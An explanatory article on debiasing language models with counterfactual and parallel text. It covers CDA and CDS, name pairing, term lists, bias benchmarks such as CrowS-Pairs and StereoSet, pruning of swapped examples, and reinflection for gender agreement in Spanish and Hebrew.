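# Removing group bias from language models with counterfactual and parallel text, and why smaller societies struggle to produce it

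## What counterfactual pairs are and how they are meant to reduce bias

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context, and developers train it on a large body of text called a corpus. Along with grammar and facts, the model learns the corpus's associations between particular jobs, traits and habits and people of a particular gender, religion or caste. Debiasing is any change to data, training or output that aims to reduce such associations, whether or not it succeeds.

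One approach to debiasing changes the training text using counterfactual pairs, which are two texts that are the same except for the group they mention and whatever grammar must change with it. *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram, 2023) gives the example "The doctor went to his home" and "The doctor went to her home". If a model trains on both versions equally often, the word "doctor" no longer helps it predict the pronoun. The usual way to produce such pairs is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds the group-swapped version of each text to the training data. CDA dates from 2018, and *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as widely used.

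Researchers developed the method on English, which has plenty of text and in which swapping a word or two is often enough. A smaller society, meaning a community with few digital texts, few trained specialists or little money for the work, is at a disadvantage even if its population is large. Its language is often low-resource, with little usable digital text and few language-processing tools. Studies apply this label differently. Some count Indonesian as low-resource despite its many speakers, while Vashishtha and colleagues list it as high-resource but place it in class 3 on a scale from 0 (least text and tools) to 5.

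### From a skewed corpus to a group association

Training works by prediction. A left-to-right model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, predicts each word from the words before it. A masked model, such as Google's BERT from 2018, fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. For a left-to-right model, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training reduces as

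L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the word at position t. This quantity, the loss, is small when the model gave high probability to the words that actually came next. For a masked model the sum runs over the hidden words only, and the model predicts each of them from the words left visible.

Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences that pair "engineer" with a pronoun, 80 of them with "he" and 20 with "she". A model has to fill in the pronoun. If it gives probability p to "he" and 1 − p to "she", its average loss over the 100 sentences is

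−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.8, where it comes to about 0.50. A model that treated the two pronouns alike, with p = 0.5, would have a loss of 0.69. So training pushes the model towards the skew, simply because the skew is useful for prediction. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, observed this during training. They followed a language model and a second system that works out which words refer to the same person, and in both of them gender bias grew as the loss fell.

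A male-to-female ratio of 80 to 20 is realistic. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that over 80% of the people and other entities referred to with gendered pronouns in OntoNotes 5.0, a standard English corpus, were male. Mentions of males were also more than twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of females. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) attribute the imbalance in the engineer example to the actual shortage of women in engineering. They warn that a system that filters job applications could turn that imbalance into a preference for male engineers.

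Group bias is a systematic difference in what a model says or predicts that depends on the social group mentioned and not on anything relevant to the task. A model that predicts "he" for an engineer is in one sense right about its corpus, but whether the prediction is a fault depends on the use. A pronoun is irrelevant to whether an applicant can design bridges, so a hiring filter that responds to it shows group bias. A model that predicts "her" later in a sentence that began with "she" is only following English grammar. Drawing this line takes judgement. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, use the term "gendered correlations" instead of "bias" because they regard bias and fairness as subjective and specific to a culture.

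A study's axis is the dimension along which it distinguishes groups, such as gender, religion, caste or ethnicity. Most of the early work uses gender as the axis and treats it as having two values, largely because English has a short list of ready-made opposites such as he/she and actor/actress. A list of words or names to be swapped with one another is called a term list.

### The condition a model should meet

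Lu and colleagues borrowed the reasoning behind pairs from causal testing. Take two cases that differ in one respect only, run both through the system, and read any difference in the result as the effect of that one respect. Let x be a text, c(x) its counterfactual, and f(x) the model's prediction. The aim is then

f(x) = f(c(x))

For a language model, this means that a word that doesn't itself indicate a group should be equally likely after either version of a text. In an illustration by Lu and colleagues, the natural logarithm of the probability of "doctor" is −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", so "doctor" is about 5% more likely after the male pronoun. For "nurse" the values are −8.99 and −8.97, so "nurse" is about 2% more likely after the female pronoun.

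They define the bias of a scoring function s over a set D of pairs (a, b) as the average gap:

B(D) = E[s(a) − s(b)]

To summarize the results for many occupations, they calculate B for each one and average the absolute values. Without the absolute values, a male-leaning "doctor" and a female-leaning "nurse" would partly cancel out, and a thoroughly stereotyped model could score near zero.

The equation only makes sense if c changes the group and nothing else. In English, changing one pronoun can be enough. In Spanish, all three words of *el ingeniero experto* (the skilled engineer) must change to give *la ingeniera experta*. Otherwise the second text is ungrammatical and differs from the first in more than gender.

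### Three ways of using the swapped text

In the notation of Lu and colleagues, a training set D consists of inputs x with correct answers y, and CDA turns it into

D ∪ {(c(x), y)}

The swap leaves the answer y unchanged. For example, if the task is to decide whether two expressions refer to the same person, and "the doctor" and "he" do in the original sentence, then "the doctor" and "she" must in the swapped one. A language model needs no separate answers, since the text itself supplies the words to predict.

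Researchers have used the swapped text in three ways, and the engineer sentences give a different count under each.

| Training text | "he" | "she" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Two-sided CDA | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| One-sided CDA | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| CDS, probability one half | 50 on average | 50 on average | 100 |

Two-sided CDA keeps the originals and adds the copies. The 80 "he" sentences produce 80 new "she" sentences, the 20 "she" sentences produce 20 new "he" sentences, and each pronoun ends with 100. The loss in the pronoun example is now smallest at p = 0.5, so the skew no longer helps the model to predict. This is weaker than requiring f(x) = f(c(x)), because the loss does not compare the two members of a pair or penalise a difference between them. Two-sided CDA relies on ordinary training with the balanced data to reduce that difference.

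One-sided CDA trains only on the swapped copies, 20 with "he" and 80 with "she". These are as skewed as the original, so the method makes sense only as extra training for a model that has already trained on ordinary text, where the second skew counteracts the first. It is hard to judge how much extra training to do. With enough of it, the best prediction becomes p = 0.2, which reverses the stereotype. When Webster and colleagues tried both forms during development, the one-sided form moved their measures further but was prone to over-correction, and sometimes left a link between gender and profession opposite to the one in the original data.

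Counterfactual data substitution (CDS) randomly replaces texts with their swapped versions, so the corpus does not grow. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *It's All in the Name* because doubling a corpus makes it unlike natural text. Nearly every word then occurs an even number of times, and the vocabulary is too small for the corpus's length. CDS swaps each document as a whole, with probability one half, so a person's gender stays the same from one sentence to the next.

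The expected number of engineer sentences with "he" is half of 80 plus half of 20, or 50, but a single run will usually differ slightly. If each sentence is in its own document, the standard deviation is 5, and most runs would leave between 45 and 55 sentences with "he". The results would vary more if some documents contained several of these sentences. This variation hardly matters for a common word in a large corpus, but it could matter for a group that the corpus mentions only a few dozen times.

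### Two meanings of "parallel corpus"

In all three methods, a program does the swapping. People can write the second text instead, and a collection of the resulting pairs is called a rewrite corpus. It is a parallel corpus of counterfactual pairs, and developers can use it to train a model to rewrite more text. In 2019 Zmigrod and colleagues knew of no annotated corpus of paired sentences for changing grammatical gender, and had native speakers prepare 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences just to test their program. A later example is PANDA, a large human-annotated dataset. Parihar and colleagues describe how researchers used it to train a model that changes the demographic group in a text.

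In most of language technology, "parallel corpus" instead means a translation corpus, which contains the same sentences in two languages. Sources include film subtitles and the Bible. Xu and colleagues describe a dataset that covers more than 1,500 languages by using only Bible translations, so all of its text is religious. A translation corpus does not by itself balance groups, since a faithful translation of 80 sentences about male engineers adds 80 more sentences about male engineers.

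A single dataset can contain both counterfactual pairs and translation pairs. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) describes a rough way to build one by swapping the gendered words in the English half of a translation corpus, then using an existing translation model to translate the changed sentences. Each original sentence then has both a translation and a counterfactual, and the counterfactual has its own translation.

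### The first English experiments

Zhao and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to reduce gender bias by adding gender-swapped data. Lu and colleagues independently developed much the same method in the same year and named it counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

Zhao and colleagues wrote WinoBias, a test of coreference resolution, which is the task of deciding which words refer to the same person. Its 3,160 sentences cover 40 occupations. In half of the cases, the pronoun refers to someone in an occupation where most workers are of that gender, according to US labour statistics, and in the other half to someone in an occupation where most are not. On the harder type of sentence, which can be resolved only with knowledge of the world, the best system of the time scored 76.0 out of 100 on stereotypical cases and 49.4 on the others, a gap of 26.6 points.

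Replacing names with neutral codes narrowed the gap to 21.3. Adding gender-swapped training text narrowed it to 5.9, and correcting the system's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) narrowed it to 1.1. The final scores were 63.9 on the stereotypical cases and 62.8 on the rest. The system had become worse on the former and better on the latter, as one would expect if it had relied on the stereotype for some of its right answers. Its score on ordinary text fell from 67.7 to 66.3.

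Zhao and colleagues also swapped the genders in their ordinary test text and ran the same kind of system on it. The score fell by only half a point, from 66.4 to 65.9. The system often seems not to rely on the stereotype when a sentence contains enough other clues, so the large gap on WinoBias applies to sentences built to be difficult.

Lu and colleagues tried CDA on coreference and on a language model, small by later standards, that they trained on fewer than 37,000 sentences. The language model's bias measure was 0.054 before CDA, meaning that an occupation was on average about 5.5% more likely after one gender than after the other. Swapping every word on the term list cut the measure by 85%. A more careful version cut it by 46%. This version used grammatical information and did not swap words that referred to a named person, so "Queen Elizabeth" did not become "King Elizabeth". Both versions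 made the model less than 1% worse at predicting unseen text. The 85% figure somewhat overstates how well the simpler method works, because the bias test used exactly the same swap as the training data. Lu and colleagues had expected a strong result for that reason.

### How the scores work

Later studies mostly report three measures. Two come from stereotype datasets, which are collections of statements that link named groups to attributes. Researchers use these datasets to test models and sometimes to make training pairs.

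CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of English sentences written by crowdworkers in the United States. They cover nine types of bias, including race, religion, age and disability. In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked the workers to write a sentence about a disadvantaged group and then a copy about an advantaged one. One pair makes the same claim about alcoholism among people in trailer parks and among people in mansions. Each item is therefore a counterfactual pair, or close to one, in which one sentence is more stereotyping than the other.

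The score rests on the words that the two sentences share. In "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend", the shared words are "ran", "into", "old", "football" and "friend". The procedure hides each of these in turn, takes the log probability that the model gives to the hidden word, and adds up the results:

score(S) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | all other words of S)

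where the uᵢ are the shared words. The names and pronouns stay visible throughout. Otherwise "John" would win just by being a commoner name than "Shaniqua". The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence gets the higher total. A score of 50 means no overall preference, and a score of 100 means that the stereotype wins every time. BERT scored 60.5, and two other masked models of the period, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1 and 67.0.

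The procedure suits masked models, but according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), the dataset also works with left-to-right models, using ordinary log probabilities. Because the score counts which sentence in each pair the model favors but not by how much, a model with strong preferences in both directions can also reach 50. Nangia and colleagues therefore also examined the margins, which should cluster around zero for an unbiased model.

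*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) holds the group fixed and varies the attribute instead. One item gives the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with three possible fillings: "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). Other items offer three possible next sentences. The dataset has 16,995 such triplets, covering gender, profession, race and religion, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) still treats it as foundational.

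The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The authors calculate it for each group term and then average. Again 50 means no preference. A model that picked at random would also get 50, however, and so the unrelated option serves to measure whether the model can handle language at all. The language modelling score, lms, is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the unrelated one, and 100 is ideal. A combined score, icat, joins the two:

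icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. A perfect model scores 100, a random one scores 50, and one that always chooses the stereotype scores 0. Both datasets record stereotypes current in the United States. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model that does well on them may still be biased.

DisCo, short for "discovery of correlations", measures gender bias without a preset list of stereotypes. Webster and colleagues wrote templates such as "[PERSON] studied [BLANK] at college", put male and female names or nouns into the first slot, and recorded the model's three most probable words for the second. They then used a chi-squared test, corrected for being run many times, to find the words the model supplies significantly more often for one gender. The score is the average number of such words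 per template. Zero means the test found no gender difference, and there is no fixed maximum. The larger version of BERT scored 3.4 with names and 1.0 with nouns. When the researchers grouped the names and nouns at random instead of by gender, the score never exceeded 0.1, which suggests that the other scores reflect gender and not chance.

Other researchers have changed the measure while keeping its name. *FairDistillation* (2022) replaces the statistical test with differences in probability, so its scores can be negative. Vashishtha and colleagues report the fraction of filled slots with gendered associations, from 0 for a fully unbiased model to 1 for a fully biased one. Similar scores from different versions can therefore mean quite different things. The smaller BERT scored 0.8 with nouns on the original measure, meaning less than one gendered word per template. XLM-R, a multilingual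 model, scored 0.78 for English on Vashishtha and colleagues' version, meaning that 78% of the filled slots had gendered associations.

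## Choosing the groups and swapping the words

The simplest way to make counterfactual pairs takes a term list, a corpus and a short program. Someone chooses an axis and the groups to compare along it, lists the words that mark those groups, and matches each word with its counterpart. The program then swaps the listed words in the corpus. If man/woman is on the list, "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". Finally, someone checks a sample of the output.

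A word belongs on a gender list if gender is part of its meaning. "Aunt" belongs, but "nurse" doesn't, even if most nurses are women. *GKnow* (2026), a test of how far a model's gender bias is entangled with its factual knowledge of gender, uses such a list. The list is mostly family words such as "nephew" and "niece", plus a few others such as "monk" and "nun".

Words from even a short list appear in a good deal of text. In the corpus Lu and colleagues used for their language model, about a fifth of the sentences (7,579 of 36,718) contained a gendered word. Longer passages are more likely to contain a listed word. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) used passages of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and produced swapped versions of about 78% of them for gender and 65% for race.

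### Term lists for English gender

Lu and colleagues picked their 124 pairs by hand, including he/she, king/queen and stags/hinds. Zhao and colleagues published their own lists the same year, and later studies often start from one or the other. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy took 57 gender pairs from Zhao and colleagues for *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021).

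Anyone who reuses a word list also takes over its mistakes. Lu and colleagues paired "manager" with "manageress", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected in 2019 that this preserves a male reading of a word that has become neutral. Suppose a corpus has 80 sentences with "he" and "manager" and 20 with "she" and "manager". The swapped copies contain "she" with "manageress" 80 times and "he" with "manageress" 20 times. "Manager" still occurs with "he" in 80% of cases, so the augmentation has not made its use any more balanced. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) still included the pair in its word list. Lu and colleagues also paired "governor" with "matron", which changes the job as well as the gender.

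Many words have more than one counterpart. "Her" corresponds to "him" when it is an object and to "his" when it is a possessive. A program that always chose "his" would turn "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of his". Lu and colleagues solved this with part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role and give the correct "his teacher was proud of him". Meade and colleagues' list pairs "guy" with both "gal" and "girl", and "lady" with both "gentleman" and "lord", so a program also needs a rule for choosing between these. In languages with more grammatical agreement than English, the words around the swapped one must change too.

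Other words have several meanings, only one of which concerns gender. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran a widely used swapping program on short professional biographies. It changed a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Its word list also lacked himself/herself, so when it turned Laura's biography into Anthony's, he discovered "his passion for programming after teaching herself some Python".

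They measured such damage by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. The original biographies scored 56.6. Swapping gendered words but not first names raised the score to 72.8, while swapping names as well raised it only to 59.8. On a set of online comments, where the originals scored 100.8, the score was higher with name swaps (109.5) than without them (104.6). An average can hide individual absurd errors, so someone still has to read some of the output.

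### Pairing first names

The more careful version of CDA by Lu and colleagues does not swap gendered words that refer to named people. Hall Maudslay and colleagues pointed out that in "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", the pronoun therefore stays male in the copy, so the corpus contains the association between men and success twice.

If half of the 80 "he" sentences and half of the 20 "she" sentences in the engineer example refer to a named person, two-sided CDA with this exception gives 130 sentences with "he" and 70 with "she". A full swap would give 100 of each. Hall Maudslay and colleagues say the exception could even reinforce a bias. That is a little strong as a claim about proportions, since the male share in this example falls from 80% to 65%, but it would stay at 80% if every sentence named its engineer.

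Their solution was to swap the names as well. They took first names from the records of the United States Social Security Administration, which count how often applicants of each gender had each name, and chose the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender. Each name then needed a fixed partner, similar to it in two respects:

- **Frequency.** If the common name James became the rare name Sybil, Sybil would occur almost entirely in contexts written about men, and would simply take over the male associations of James.
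- **Gender-specificity.** Taylor is a name for both men and women. If it were John's partner, some passages about a man called Taylor would become passages about a man called John, with female pronouns.

To satisfy both, they plotted each name by its number of male and female bearers, then used the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, to find the set of pairs with the smallest total distance between partners. They also ran a program that recognises names in context, so that "amber", "rose" and "mark" would stay unchanged when used as ordinary words.

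The method has the same weaknesses as the name records it relies on. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) describes problems of validity and ethics in inferring a person's social group from a name. Three of its authors are trans and have names that popular inference methods probably cannot interpret. Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that their list of names is American and assumes two genders. They suggest that names could also be used for race, but expect suitable pairs to be hard to find.

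### The tests on Gigaword and Wikipedia

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared their methods on two English corpora, Wikipedia and Gigaword, a large collection of news text. They trained word2vec on each version of each corpus. This program produces a vector, or word embedding, for each word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The main alternative to swapping was an older method that corrects the vectors instead of the corpus. It looks for a direction in which pairs such as man/woman differ, and removes the component along that direction from words that should be neutral.

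They first tested direct bias, the association of a word with explicitly gendered words. For a word w, let

s(w) = (average similarity to male words) − (average similarity to female words)

For two sets of words, such as X for mathematics and Y for art, the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A d of zero means no difference, and a positive d means that the mathematics words are closer to the male ones.

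| Method | Gigaword: maths/art | Gigaword: science/arts | Wikipedia: maths/art | Wikipedia: science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| CDA, plain swap | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDS, named people left alone | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| CDS, names swapped | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Vector correction, with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

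Swapping names helped on both corpora, but substantial bias remained on Wikipedia. The vector correction did better there once it had the list of names. A third test measured how close male and female first names were to career and family words. On Gigaword, CDS with names reduced d only from 1.74 to 1.45, while the vector correction with names reduced it to 0.59.

The methods ranked differently on indirect bias, which links words that are not themselves gendered. "Football" and "business", for example, may end up close together because both occur near male words. The researchers took the 1,000 most gender-biased words in the original vectors and checked whether an algorithm that sorts words into clusters still separated the male-leaning from the female-leaning ones. CDS with names reduced the purity of the clusters by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. The vector correction, with the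 same names, reduced it by 11% and 1%. The longer word list therefore cannot fully explain why swapping worked.

Much of the pattern remained. After CDS with names on Wikipedia, a classifier trained on 1,000 biased words could still predict the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Hall Maudslay and colleagues do not think every such link should disappear. "Engineer" and "car" may both lean male, but they also have an obvious connection unrelated to gender.

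Swapping did little harm to the vectors' usefulness. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.385 to 0.380 on Gigaword. The researchers also tested analogies that should hold in any fair model, such as boy is to girl as nephew is to niece. Swapping led to fewer errors than leaving the vectors untreated, although the improvement on Wikipedia was not always significant. The best vector correction raised the error rate on Gigaword from 9.3% to 27.1%, which suggests that it removes legitimate information about gender along with the bias.

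The evidence for swapping names is stronger than the evidence for substitution. CDS usually scored slightly better than the matching form of CDA, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Tokpo and Calders note that nobody had shown empirically that duplicated text causes the supposed harm. CDS does take about half as long to train, because its corpus is half the size. All these results are for word2vec, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so they may not carry over to models such as BERT that take account of context.

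### Axes with more than two groups

For race, Meade and colleagues used six sets of three terms, including black/caucasian/asian and africa/europe/asia. For religion, they used another six, including judaism/christianity/islam and synagogue/church/mosque. With three groups, a word no longer has a single opposite, so the swapping procedure also needs a way to choose between two replacements.

Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, give two conditions that a swap should meet. First, it must be consistent. In the sentence "The rabbi left the synagogue to meet the priest", if "rabbi" becomes "imam", then "synagogue" must become "mosque" and not "church". Second, it must avoid collisions. If "rabbi" and "priest" both became "imam", the sentence would no longer be about two religions. Their program therefore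 replaces each group in the sentence with a new one and never uses the same replacement twice.

If there are N groups on the axis and a sentence mentions n of them, the number of possible new versions is

N! / (N − n)! − 1

With three religions, a sentence that mentions one has two alternatives, and the rabbi's sentence has five. Xie and Lukasiewicz draw two alternatives at random for each sentence, so that sentences with many alternatives do not dominate the corpus. *GRADIEND* (2025) instead treats each direction, such as Asian to Black, as a separate dataset. For religion, *RedditBias* (2021) uses a pair of groups and swaps only from the minority to the majority, so it adds "that Christian is dangerous" to match "that Muslim is dangerous". This applies the insult to both groups equally, but the model still trains on it.

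Choosing the members of a set is difficult too. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) compiled nine race words from two American datasets and let any of them replace any other. "White" can therefore become "caucasian", which names the same group, and "asian" can become "oriental", which many readers find offensive.

Words for race and religion are more ambiguous than words for gender. "Black" is also a colour, so a program that ignores context will turn "black coffee" into "caucasian coffee" and "a black dress" into "an asian dress". Continents are poor substitutes for races, because a program that exchanges "Africa" and "Europe" will also change a sentence about the Sahara to say that it is in Europe. Religious terms overlap in ways that the word sets do not allow for. Hindus also have priests, for example, so replacing "priest" with "imam" can wrongly turn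 a Hindu priest into a Hindu imam.

The groups also have different histories. "He" and "she" are interchangeable in most sentences about ordinary life, but a sentence about slavery, partition or pilgrimage is usually about a particular people. For example, replacing "Islam" with "Judaism" in "Islam began in Mecca" makes a true sentence false.

A longer list of word pairs is easy to generate but less reliable. *MAFIA* (2024) used a generative model to extend a set of existing pairs. Many of the suggestions were improbable or uninteresting, and the final list had 68 pairs for gender, 156 for race and 86 for religion.

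Xie and Lukasiewicz found that training on swapped text worked less well for race and religion than for gender, and suggest that short, noisy word lists may be responsible. Their best method for gender moved BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 57.3 to 51.7, where 50 is ideal, but the same method worsened the religion score from 62.9 to 68.0. Using similar lists, Meade and colleagues improved GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 62.9 to 51.4, but not its StereoSet score. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 religious pairs, so each pair is worth almost a full point and changes of a few points mean little. Short lists are a plausible explanation, but these results don't establish it.

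### What to leave unswapped

*Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models resolve pronouns, rejects a swapped text if it contradicts common knowledge, for instance by giving a historical person the opposite gender, or if its meaning has changed so much that the original answer no longer holds. These criteria and the errors above suggest some working rules.

| Leave unswapped | Original | Faulty swap |
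|---|---|---|
| Biological facts | "The uterus grows during a woman's pregnancy." | "The uterus grows during a man's pregnancy." |
| Named historical people | "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911." | "Marie Curie won his second Nobel Prize in 1911." |
| Texts about discrimination | "The law barred women from voting." | "The law barred men from voting." |
| Group statistics | "Women hold 15% of the posts." | "Men hold 15% of the posts." |
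| Titles of works | "King Bob's New Clothes" | "Queen Lula's New Clothes" |
| Unrelated meanings | "a black car" | "a caucasian car" |

The book title comes from a biography that Tokpo and Calders ran through the name-swapping program. In the program's output, the biography's subject is credited with a book that does not exist.

The rule about historical people conflicts with swapping names, because swapping every name falsifies the record but leaving every named person unchanged preserves much of the bias. A reasonable compromise is to swap the names of private individuals and invented characters, and to keep a list of public figures whose names, pronouns and titles stay as they are. The rule about discrimination is the hardest to automate, because texts about discrimination use the same words as other texts. A program could skip sentences with words such as "barred", "suffrage" or "segregation",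 but it would miss many sentences about discrimination, and someone who knows the history has to choose the words.

### The objection that swapping erases real differences

Some critics will object that the whole procedure gives a false picture of the world. Men and women hold different jobs and religions have different doctrines, but the swapped corpus presents them as interchangeable. Parihar and colleagues make the related complaint that plain swaps ignore the social context of the attribute they change.

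The usual reply is that swapping should change associations and leave recorded facts alone. "Women hold 15% of the posts" is a recorded fact. A model trained on thousands of sentences like "The engineer finished his lunch" learns to expect "he" for engineers, even though no such sentence makes a claim about engineers in general. If the program swaps only sentences of this second kind, the model can still learn the true percentage without treating an applicant's gender as evidence of skill.

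The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on telling the two kinds of sentence apart, which a term list cannot do. The objection therefore applies mainly to swapping that relies on a term list alone, rather than to careful swapping. It is also stronger for religion and ethnicity than for gender, because a larger share of the sentences that mention religious and ethnic groups are about their particular beliefs or history.

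Xie and Lukasiewicz checked how much factual knowledge models keep after gender swapping. In one test, they asked the models where and when people were born and where they died. After debiasing with the method that had worked best for gender, the share of questions for which BERT's top ten answers included the right one fell from 28.7% to 22.0%. For GPT-2, the share rose from 10.9% to 14.1%, which the researchers attribute to the extra training on Wikipedia. They did not compare these models with models given the same extra training on unswapped text, so the effect of the swaps themselves is unclear.

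### Pruning the swapped examples

Even correct swaps may not be worth training on. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, argue that some of the examples that CDA adds are useless, and that others are harmful because they strengthen stereotypes the model has already learned. They worked with classifiers that label a text as sexist or not, or as toxic or not, and gave every example a gender equity (GE) score:

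GE(s) = ‖f(s) − f(c(s))‖

Here f(s) is the list of raw scores that the model gives to the possible labels for text s, c(s) is the swapped text, and the bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists. A large difference means that the model's label scores depend on the gender words, so training on the swapped copy with its original label can correct this.

Swapping gender words leaves a text unchanged if it has none. A complaint about a television show scored 0.00 for this reason, while "I'm not sexist.. But women drivers are terrible" scored 0.10 when "women" became "men". Unchanged copies can make up much of the data. One of the three datasets has 16,907 tweets and only 1,617 gendered pronouns, so at least nine in ten tweets contain no gendered pronoun, although some contain names or other gendered words.

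The pruning works as follows:

1. Train the model briefly, for one pass through the data, and calculate the GE scores. Repeat from several random starting points and average the results.
2. Keep a random 30%, 40% or 50% of the original examples.
3. Add the swapped examples with the highest scores, up to half of them.
4. Try the different combinations and choose the fairest one that costs no more than 3% in performance on the task.

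Zayed and colleagues measured fairness mainly by demographic parity, which equals 1 when the classifier flags the same proportion of texts before and after a gender swap. On all three datasets, and with both BERT and RoBERTa, classifiers trained on the pruned data were fairer than those trained with CDA or CDS, and they used at most half as many examples as CDA. When the researchers added the lowest-scoring swapped examples instead, fairness was worse than with any other ranking they tried.

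This is good evidence that many swapped examples are useless, but weaker evidence that some are harmful. The pruned sets also contain fewer of the original, biased examples, which could account for part of the gain. The researchers chose the best of up to 18 combinations for their method, while CDA and CDS had no comparable search. The GE score measures only the size of a change in the model's output, so it cannot by itself distinguish a helpful example from a harmful one.

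Pruning by GE score may keep a nonsensical swap, because such a swap can also change the output a great deal. Parihar and colleagues use a filter better suited to this problem. After a larger model expands the swapped sentences, they generate several rephrasings of each and group those that mean the same thing. They then measure the uncertainty about each sentence's meaning in the model they want to debias, and discard the sentences with the highest uncertainty, for example the top 30%.

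## Languages in which one swap changes the whole sentence

A term list is not enough in a language like Spanish, where other words must agree with the noun. Here is a full sentence from Zmigrod and colleagues with its feminine counterpart:

- *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto.* (The German engineer, a man, is very skilled.)
- *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta.* (The German engineer, a woman, is very skilled.)

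Four of the six words differ. A program that swaps only the pair *ingeniero/ingeniera* would change just one of them. Adding the pair *el/la* doesn't solve the problem, because *el* also goes with masculine nouns that don't refer to the engineer. *El ingeniero abrió el libro* (the engineer opened the book) would become *La ingeniera abrió la libro*, where the second article is wrong.

The words that have to agree vary from language to language, so agreement rules written for one language are of limited use in another. Spanish verbs in the present or simple past don't mark gender, but many Hebrew verb forms do, so *katav* (he wrote) becomes *katva* (she wrote). Czech has no articles, but it marks gender in the past form of "to be", and *Dual Debiasing* (2025) uses that form to test translation models. For Polish, the prompts in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via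 instruction tuning* (2025) tell a model to adjust modifiers, predicates and any pronoun that refers to the person, throughout the text.

### From one noun to a new sentence

Changing the endings of words so that they agree with a changed word is called reinflection. Zmigrod and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. **Analyse the sentence.** A parser works out which word depends on which. Other tools label each word's part of speech, its grammatical features and its lemma (dictionary form).
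2. **Change one noun.** The program switches the tag of *ingeniero* from masculine singular to feminine singular.
3. **Infer the other tags.** A statistical model decides which of the remaining words must change gender as well.
4. **Reinflect.** A second model turns each lemma and its new tag into a written form. From *experto* and "feminine plural", for example, it should produce *expertas*.

The third step was the new contribution. It uses a Markov random field, a model that gives a probability to a whole set of labels by multiplying scores for single labels and for linked pairs of labels. For a sentence with dependency tree T and parts of speech p, the probability of a sequence of tags m is

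Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

The product runs over every link (i, j, ℓ) in the tree, where word i depends on word j and ℓ is the type of link, such as "determiner" or "subject". The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the scores by their total gives probabilities.

The factor ψ measures how well the tags of two linked words fit together. It is high for a feminine article attached to a feminine noun and low for a masculine article attached to the same noun. In the simpler of two versions,

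ψ = exp(m̄ᵢᵀ W m̄ⱼ)

where m̄ᵢ is a list of ones and zeros recording which features word i has, and W is a table of learned numbers, one for each pair of features. Each combination of two parts of speech and a link type has its own table. The program learns the tables from ordinary sentences that already have a grammatical analysis, so it needs no counterfactual pairs for training.

The factor φ favors keeping each word's original tag. It equals α, a number greater than 1, if the tag stays the same, and 1 if it changes. Without φ, the model might alter words that have nothing to do with the swap. Zmigrod and colleagues set log α to 1, so α is about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

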